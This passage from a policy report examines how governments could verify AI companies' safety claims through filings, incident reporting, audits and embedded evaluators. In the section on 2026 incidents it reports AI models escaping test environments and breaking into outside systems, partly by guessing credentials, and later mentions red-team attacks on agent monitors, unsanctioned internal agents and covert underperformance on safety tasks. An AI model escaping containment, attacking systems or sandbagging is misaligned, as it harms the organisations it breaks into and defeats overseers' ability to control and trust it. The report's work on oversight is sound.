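| Subject | What the government could write | What a committee should ask | Who might give another account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Two developers have declared five models above 10^26 operations | How does the regulator look for models that nobody declared? | Very few outsiders |
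| Testing | An independent body tested all five before release | Did users receive the versions that the body tested? | Researchers who repeat the tests on the released models |
| Incidents | The regulator has received three reports | Why did all three come from one developer? | Business customers and the developers' staff |
| Enforcement | The regulator has strong powers and has imposed no penalties | How many investigations has it opened? | Former officials and parliamentary auditors |

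The government's column makes State A look well run, although one developer altered two models after their tests and the regulator has never opened an investigation. The committee would get the most from a list of issues by asking for facts that could embarrass the government, such as the date each developer last changed each model. If the government answers by copying the reports that developers already file under AI laws, the committee gains no independent evidence.

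A credible shadow report needs its own source of facts, which is harder to find in AI than in human rights. A torture victim knows what happened, and a lawyer or doctor may be able to confirm it. If an AI company skips a test, people outside it may not notice. University researchers can examine a released model but not one a developer uses only internally. Testing firms know much more, but they may have signed confidentiality agreements or depend on developers for income. A rival company may have the expertise and motive to complain, though the committee would need to check its claims. A developer's own staff can reveal what outsiders cannot see, if the law protects them.

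State A could make shadow reports more useful by giving approved researchers access to both the tested and the released version of each model. Without that access, a shadow report would mostly comment on the government's figures. State A could also fund this work through a body that neither the regulator nor the developers control.

An AI committee would probably have a lighter workload than the human rights committees. If ten states had large developers, reviewing each state every year would mean ten reviews a year, compared with about 86 across the human rights system in 2026. The committee could hold each review on a fixed date whether or not the state's report had arrived, so that governments would gain nothing by reporting late.

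### Where critics cannot speak freely

Reporting works least well in countries where nobody can safely use the findings. Creamer and Simmons found that autocracies were about as likely to report as other states, but often sent reports that concealed their failings. Local groups wrote more shadow reports as torture became more common, but were reluctant to criticise governments that tortured systematically. A lack of complaints can therefore mean either that a government has done little wrong or that criticising it is dangerous.

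Late reports are also hard to interpret. *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights* (Creamer and Simmons 2015) found that new democracies were less likely to report than other states, but that the reports they did submit were unusually good, perhaps because active citizens would read them closely. A verifier that rewarded only punctuality would rank a punctual but evasive report above an honest one that arrived a year late.

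An agreement between the United States and China would face this problem. American journalists, researchers and courts could expose weaknesses in their government's report, while Chinese critics would run much greater risks for doing the same. The country with more public criticism might then appear to perform worse, and its government could reasonably object that reporting put more pressure on it than on its rival. Foreign researchers could test models that Chinese developers release, but they could not easily learn what the Chinese regulator had ignored. A committee that received no independent account from a country would have good reason to ask for a visit instead of accepting the government's report.

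## Reports that AI companies and governments already file

A government can report only what it knows about its AI developers, and it learns much of that from documents they have to file. The EU, California and China already require such documents by law, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Two international schemes also request reports from companies or governments.

| Regime | What it makes someone disclose, and to whom | Deadline | Penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
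|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation to the AI Office on request; a public summary of training data; for the riskiest models, also risk assessments and serious incidents | Two weeks to declare a model above the threshold; 2 to 15 days for incidents under the Code of Practice | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
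| California, SB 53 | A public safety framework and a public report on each new model; confidential incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for incidents, 24 hours if lives are in danger | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports to a new state office | 72 hours for incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
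| China, filing of generative AI services | A security assessment and details of the model, to the Cyberspace Administration | Before public launch | Warnings, suspension of the service, fines under other laws | In force since August 2023 |
| OECD framework for the Hiroshima code | A company's answers to a common questionnaire, which the OECD publishes | Yearly updates | None | Voluntary, running since February 2025 |
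| Council of Europe convention | A state's account of how it applies the treaty, to the other parties | Two years after joining, then periodically | None | Not in force |

### What developers have to file

The EU's rules are the most extensive. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* explains. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

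A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out procedures for meeting these general duties. A company that signs its safety chapter gives the AI Office, the European Commission unit that enforces the rules, a safety framework and a report on each new model. The deadline for a first incident report is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Companies may refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but they must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

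California's SB 53 relies more on publication. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a report that summarises the risk assessment and outside evaluators' role in it. Incident reports stay confidential, as do summaries of the risks from models that the company uses only internally. These summaries are normally due every three months. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of incidents that does not identify the companies.

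New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act to resemble California's law, but kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

Congress could override all three state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft from June. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were negotiating another draft in September, which would override state AI laws but also give developers a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft has become law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws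 to survive November's midterm elections, though the elections could bring a federal standard. Because the federal government has no equivalent filing requirement and could remove California's, a treaty partner would be unwise to treat California's filings as a promise by the United States.

Chinese companies must file with the government before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a category that includes ordinary chatbots. The company describes its model and training data, tests the model with a large bank of questions and submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. Products built on a model that another company has already filed go through a simpler registration. The authorities publish the names of approved services and the companies behind them. The assessment mainly covers illegal or harmful content, so even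 the full filing might contain little about whether a model could help someone attack a computer network.

### Two international reporting schemes

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct. Companies answer questions on how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, took part in the first round in 2025. They all answer the same questions, so their answers are easier to compare than companies' own safety documents. But the answers are in prose, companies decide how much to include, and the OECD does not audit them. Shankar notes that one of the Hiroshima principles is to work towards reporting incidents among developers, governments and researchers, but an annual questionnaire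 will not alert anyone to an incident in time to respond.

Under the Council of Europe convention, states file the reports. Each party must describe its measures within two years of joining, in a format that the Conference of the Parties has yet to choose. Since the convention cannot enter into force before 2027, no report will be due before 2029. The convention also excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect national security, so a party could leave its most sensitive AI projects out of its report without breaking any rule.

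### How the laws handled the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) says that Google reported a similar case in September, in which its Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing passwords and other credentials.

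Incident reporting is meant to alert regulators to such events, but it contributed little here. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai). California's SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to Pho (2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts a developer's loss of control over a model as an incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

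The EU has gone further by letting its regulator make its own inquiries. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). An implementing regulation that followed on 10 August covers how companies must give access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts and how it protects confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

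The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reported that more than 30 companies received requests. For the most advanced models, the office asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor use. For example, it asked whether a model runs in an environment it cannot break out of.

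OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month or in January.

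The legal basis for any penalty is uncertain. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as the first test of the exemption's limits. It is also unclear whether State A's 15-day deadline applies to incidents that occur before a model reaches the market.

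The EU acted quickly by the standards of international peer review, sending its first requests three weeks after it gained the power to send them. But it was responding to events that the companies had already made public. A company that had kept quiet might have received only the general questions in August, unless a victim or an employee came forward. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could make it less dependent on what developers choose to disclose.

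The office also has few people to read what it receives. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A study by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In March 2026, before the office had powers to enforce the rules, an official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, even through the mandatory summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

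### The White House accord

The US government responded to the same incidents with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord's four points. Companies will adopt internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They will give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems. Outside evaluators will assess the companies, and an independent committee of each company's board will review progress reports on the controls.

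The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have the expertise to notice each other's failures and a commercial reason to point them out, but they also share an interest in avoiding regulation and cannot see one another's internal controls. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

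It is unclear whether the accord will gain legal force. The White House was considering this, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers and would be a natural choice to pursue a developer that misrepresented its safeguards.

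The accord in its present form gives a foreign government little evidence. Auditors may write detailed reports, but those would go to the company and its board. A public list of which audits each company had commissioned and when would be most useful to outsiders, because they could notice if one was missing.

### How companies have scored against their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on eight voluntary commitments they had made to the Biden administration, beginning in 2023. It broke the commitments down into specific criteria and gave credit for what each company had publicly disclosed. The average score was slightly above 50 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against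 theft. The average there was 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty had published one by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practice in the twelve frameworks for each criterion would have scored 52 percent. The Seoul commitments never mentioned most of these criteria, so a company could leave many of them out of its framework, and score low, without breaking its promise.

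California now requires developers to publish their frameworks and follow them, so a developer that departs from its framework may be breaking the law. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made this argument about OpenAI and the California law, SB 53, in September 2026. According to the article, OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on the danger of losing control of a model, but had not done so for its latest releases. An outside group could notice this because OpenAI had made a specific promise about a public document. If OpenAI had promised only to carry out the assessments, outsiders could not have known whether it did.

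Scores based on public documents can be too low or too high. A company with excellent security may publish nothing about it because the details would help thieves, and this is probably true of some of the eleven companies that scored zero for protecting weights. A company can also publish good documents while its practices are poor. The New York Times reported in 2026 that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach, and that the company had ignored them. Someone who read only what OpenAI published would not have learned of those warnings. The top score of 83 percent doesn't contradict this report, because it came from earlier documents and covered many other subjects.

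Companies also write the commitments that others score them on, and a developer that commits to little can easily keep every commitment. Downs and colleagues make a similar argument about states that sign only shallow treaties. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A perfect record may therefore only mean that the company has lowered its standard, so a verifier should keep old versions of the framework and compare them.

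### What a foreign government could see of State A

If State A adopted California's reporting rules and applied them to both of its developers, some of the facts from the earlier example would be public, some would be in the regulator's confidential files, and some would be neither public nor on file with the regulator.

| Fact about State A | Public filings | Regulator's confidential files |
|---|---|---|
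| Two developers have released five models above the threshold | Yes, through the report on each model | Yes |
| An independent body tested all five | Yes, in the developers' own summaries | More detail, if the regulator asks for it |
| One developer altered two models after their tests | No, unless it publishes a new report | Only if the regulator asks or the developer reports the change |
| All three incident reports came from the same developer | No, because the yearly summary omits names | Yes |
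| The regulator has never opened an investigation | Not in any company filing | Yes, in its own case records |
| A developer uses a model only internally | Usually not | In part, through the regular risk summaries |
| An undeclared facility has trained another model | No | No |

The first two rows also make State A look best. A foreign government with access only to public filings would see five tested models and a modest number of incidents, but none of the three facts that gave State A poor ratings for effectiveness. The anonymous incident summary is especially unhelpful because it hides the fact that one of the two developers has never reported anything. Naming the companies would solve this but might discourage them from reporting. State A could instead publish how many developers had filed at least one report, but with only two developers, people in the industry would soon guess which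 one had not.

A government can obtain confidential filings from foreign companies by regulating its own market. The AI Act applies to companies outside the EU that offer their models there, so the AI Office can demand documents from American developers that no American federal agency requires. In this respect, the EU is already verifying the conduct of companies on another state's territory without a treaty or that state's consent. This works because the companies want European customers. It works less well for models that a developer keeps for internal use, and hardly at all between the United States and China. The main American developers do not offer their models in China, so Beijing learns nothing about them from its filing rules.

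Governments without such a market would need an agreement to see the files. State A's regulator might keep the copies but let visiting assessors read them in its offices, as FATF assessors do with other sensitive records. Governments might prefer to tell each other about urgent incidents directly.

Lawsuits and share offerings also produce documents that safety laws do not. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, and the claimants may be able to obtain internal records. Duball reports that Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share offering that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so companies have a strong reason to be frank in it. A verifier could compare what State A's developers tell investors about risk with what they tell the regulator.

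### Common formats, audit trails and penalties for false statements

More reports would not fill the gaps in State A's table. A verifier would learn more from shorter filings that it could compare, trace and trust. A developer could send its regulator a thousand pages on each of the five models and never mention that it changed two of them after the tests. Long reports may even help a company hide a problem by making it harder to find.

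Incident reports from different jurisdictions can be compared only if they use common definitions. If an AI agent broke into a company's network and stole data but injured nobody, the developer might owe the EU a report within five days and California no report at all. So if one government announced twelve incidents and another announced none, the difference might be due entirely to their laws. A common form could record the model's name and the dates when the incident began, when the developer noticed it and when the developer reported it to the regulator. A verifier could then calculate how long each developer took to report and whether it missed the deadline. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that California's choices in applying SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world. If other governments copied California's forms as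 well as its rules, their figures would be easier to compare.

An audit trail lets someone check a statement later against a record that the company cannot change unnoticed. For State A's testing rule, the record could be a fingerprint of the model, which is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the model's file. Changing even one number in the file would almost certainly change the string, and the string does not reveal the model's contents. The testing body would send the regulator the fingerprint of the version it tested, and the developer would file the fingerprint of the version it released. In State A, three of the five pairs would match.

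A mismatch would give the regulator a reason to ask what had changed and whether the tests needed repeating. It would not prove wrongdoing, because a harmless correction also changes the fingerprint. Even if the fingerprints matched, someone would have to confirm on the company's own computers that customers use the version on file.

A verifier can rely more on a filing when false statements in it carry penalties. The EU can fine a provider that answers a request for information with incorrect, incomplete or misleading material. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The OECD framework has no penalty of its own.

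A larger fine can deter false reports even when detection is less likely. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in yearly sales could gain $10 million by filing a false report, and would lose that gain if caught. Under the deterrence condition, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would deter the developer only if the chance of detection were above 91 percent (10/11). The EU's maximum of 3 percent of sales, or $300 million, would require a chance of only about 3 percent (10/310). Regulators seldom impose the maximum, and one deception can involve several violations, so the real difference is probably smaller.

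Fines don't deter false reports if the regulator never checks for them. State A's developers have never seen their regulator open an investigation, so they may put the chance of detection close to zero. To judge how far to trust State A's filings, a foreign verifier could start by asking how often the regulator has compared a filing with the developer's own records, and what it found.

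## Third-party audits and tests of AI companies

State A's regulator has never compared a developer's filing with the developer's own records, but an outside auditor could. In a third-party audit, a body independent of the company examines its safety claims, using access to records, staff and systems that the public does not have. Audits often include tests of a model for dangerous capabilities. A company can also commission these tests alone, but the tester then learns very little about the company itself.

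### What an auditor examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed framework so far. The lead organisation behind it, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), is a non-profit that promotes such audits. The paper proposes that auditors cover deliberate misuse of AI systems, unintended system behaviour, theft of models or users' data, and wider social harms such as addiction. For each risk, the auditor would check whether the company's claims are true and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

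Much of the evidence comes from outside the model. Governance records can show who decided to release it and what they knew at the time. Engineers can say in an interview whether their colleagues follow the written procedure. The auditor also looks at how the company trains its models and divides its compute between projects, and how well it protects the models against theft.

Brundage and colleagues want this breadth because a company can do harm through a model it never releases, as in the Hugging Face breach. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

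### Levels of assurance

Two audits of the same company can justify very different degrees of confidence, so Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four "AI Assurance Levels". At level 1, which they described in January 2026 as the best existing practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mainly assess one system. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust and assess the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced.

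A business customer might be content with level 1, since it has little reason to suspect forged records. A rival government worries about forgery, and perhaps about the host government encouraging it, so it would want level 4, which nobody can deliver.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. Each finding would list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when one of them fails, which can happen within days as a company adjusts its system. Under that rule, State A's test results for two of its five models would have lapsed on the day the developer altered those models.

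### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, developers controlled what outside testers could publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes contracts that required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing and treated anything an unreleased model produced as confidential.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, obtained better terms in February and March 2026, when it studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. The companies could remove confidential details but had no right to approve the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have begun running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made such an operation very hard to stop. Any company could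 have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that this influenced how hard it contested their redactions.

After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR staff have Anthropic equipment, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, explains that Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. METR also works with other developers, and Anthropic considers the architecture risky to leak and seldom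 relevant to safety.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can demand the removal of information in categories agreed beforehand, and it makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into one of them, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes. METR may still tell readers how much access it actually had. Anthropic's other evaluators work under stricter terms, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need its approval to publish.

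OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) collected the terms for three of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The fourth, Transluce, published its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Scope | Publication | What the company can keep out | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
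| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, across risks, incidents and safeguards | No veto by Anthropic | Material in agreed categories | METR took none for its autumn assessment, apart from free use of models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, on whether models try to subvert human control | Two reports, including the questions Apollo could not answer | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | OpenAI offers pay as a general policy |
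| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a test of its monitoring | Independent, though OpenAI may ask for a delay | Confidential information | Same general policy, which evaluators may decline |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce has editorial control | Non-public information, and all results on models used only internally | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
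| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings as the work proceeds, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information | OpenAI offers pay as a general policy |

These terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to its staff. Apollo must inform OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who approaches its team. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

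Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also means that OpenAI could find out which engineer had given Apollo a serious warning, and the engineer would know this before speaking.

### What the evaluators have found

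METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic several times. On 20 October it reviewed part of the company's August risk report, under older terms that gave Anthropic a veto, which the company did not use. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. According to 春夏冬, METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a high risk. After reading the unpublished version of the risk report, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, so anyone who read only the public version would have trusted the safeguards too much.

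METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the risk had been low, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Redaction limited what outsiders could learn from METR's longest published assessment at Anthropic. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most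 of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers cannot check most of its reasoning.

An evaluator can also test a safeguard by attacking it. In separate three-week exercises in 2026, METR staff tried to defeat parts of the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Someone from Redwood Research joined them for the second exercise. Evidence from a successful attack is easier for a foreign government to use because it doesn't depend on the evaluator's general impression of the company.

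For other claims there may be no accepted test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" is premature for loss of human control. Companies make few standardised claims about it that could be checked, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine its developers. On such questions a foreign government would rely on the auditor's judgement, so it would have good reason to ask for the evidence as well as the conclusion.

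### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies often pay their own auditors. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic would prefer funding from governments or a pooled fund, but no such system exists. Its target date for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators is 15 December 2026. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months and can afford to turn down fees, but it still needs companies to give it access.

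An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much an auditor's dependence on a client can matter (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Gujarat required its more polluting factories to submit yearly reports from outside auditors, whom the factories chose and paid. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for 233 factories, selected at random, while 240 others stayed under the old rules. They studied all 473 factories over two years.

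Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technical staff then revisited a random sample of factories to repeat the auditors' measurements ("back-checks"). In the second year, auditors could also earn more by reporting accurately.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of readings for smoke and dust exceeded the legal limit, while back-checks put the true figure at 59 percent. Many false readings sat just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that was actually over the limit. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and were more honest under the new ones, so a lack of skill cannot explain the difference. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with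 the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

The main changes were introduced together, so the experiment did not measure their separate effects. Central payment would be the simplest to transfer to AI, because a government could charge each developer a levy and pay the auditors itself. Back-checks would also transfer, since a second team could repeat some of the first team's tests on the same model. Random assignment would do less, because a country with two developers may have only three or four organisations that can audit them, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors. Paying auditors for accuracy would be the hardest to transfer. A second measurement of a chimney's emissions can show whether an auditor misreported them, but two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model is deceptive.

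A factory under the new rules also could not shut out an auditor it disliked, whereas AI developers in the United States decide which evaluators to admit and can end the arrangement. Even with central payment, auditors would still depend on developers for access unless they had a legal right to it.

### Government testers

Public institutes avoid some of these problems because taxpayers fund them. In late 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and OpenAI names both institutes among its partners. The companies agreed to the tests, so the British institute, like the EU's AI Office, could examine foreign developers without a treaty. But a government that wants its own companies to succeed may judge them less sceptically, and an institute that depends on voluntary access has to keep the companies willing to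 grant it.

Ten members, including the United States, the UK, the EU, Japan and Singapore but not China, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. In the network's first joint exercise, specialists from three countries tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. Two governments could therefore test the same model honestly and reach different conclusions. They would need to agree on the tasks, tools and number of attempts before either could treat a discrepancy as a sign of cheating.

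### What a model test can show

Evaluators can prove that a model has a dangerous capability much more easily than they can prove that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a well-defended practice network even once, it has the capability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators made too few attempts or gave it poor tools, or that its safeguards made it refuse.

If a model has a 1 percent chance of succeeding at a certain attack on each attempt, an evaluator who tries 100 times has a 37 percent chance of seeing only failures (0.99^100). After 300 attempts, that chance falls to about 5 percent. The result also covers only the tasks, tools and instructions that the evaluator used, and a determined attacker may have better ones. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said at a conference, according to EconoTimes, that a weaker model with better surrounding software can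 outperform a stronger one. A test of the model alone would not measure the effect of that software.

For its earlier tests on biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI gave outside organisations versions of its models with fewer safeguards, which let them distinguish what a model could not do from what it would refuse to do. It also let some evaluators read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to look for signs of deception. Models do not always perform at their full ability, as OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026).

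Some tests are too expensive for outsiders to repeat. When OpenAI released a model whose weights anyone could download, it tested whether a criminal could retrain the model for biological or cyber attacks. Few organisations outside the leading developers have the equipment and skills for these experiments, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods and results. The reviewers' advice changed the final experiments, and OpenAI published which suggestions it adopted and why it rejected the others. Such a review can find a bad method, but the reviewers still have to trust the company's data.

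Even a thorough test may examine a different version of a model from the one released. Developers keep training a model after an early test, change its instructions, connect it to new tools or loosen its safeguards. Matching digital fingerprints would show that the tested and released model files are identical, but not that the released product uses the same tools and safeguards as the tested version. Proving that a file came from the declared training run also requires records of the computation.

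### When a foreign government could rely on a domestic audit

A government that accepts another country's audits needs grounds for trusting the auditors, the people who supervise them, and the rules on what the auditors may see.

An accreditation body examines whether an auditor has the skills, independence and procedures for the job, and can later withdraw its approval. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities, because few organisations are expert in all of cybersecurity, biology and corporate governance. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit under final government control that would set standards and discipline audit firms that don't meet them. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to inspect the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges.

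American politicians and campaigners disagree on whether the state should license AI evaluators. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Licensing would keep out firms that sell easy approvals. But it could also slow the growth of a field with very few qualified organisations, and it would let a government exclude an auditor whose findings embarrassed it.

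An auditor's licence is useful to a foreign government only if that government trusts the licensing authority. Without licences, the government would have to investigate every auditor itself, and a developer could choose the most lenient one. An accreditation body with foreign members on its board might be a reasonable compromise. Standard contracts and published financial ties, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, would help under either system.

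Under mutual recognition, each government accepts the other's inspections in place of its own. The United States and the EU do this for drug factories. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first assessed the inspectorates of the EU's member states and observed some of the European inspectorates' audits of one another. It recognised the inspectorates in groups as it became satisfied with them, and finished in July 2019. Each side can still inspect a factory itself. The two sides trust each other's inspections because they spent years watching how the other's inspectors work, and they began as allies with similar rules.

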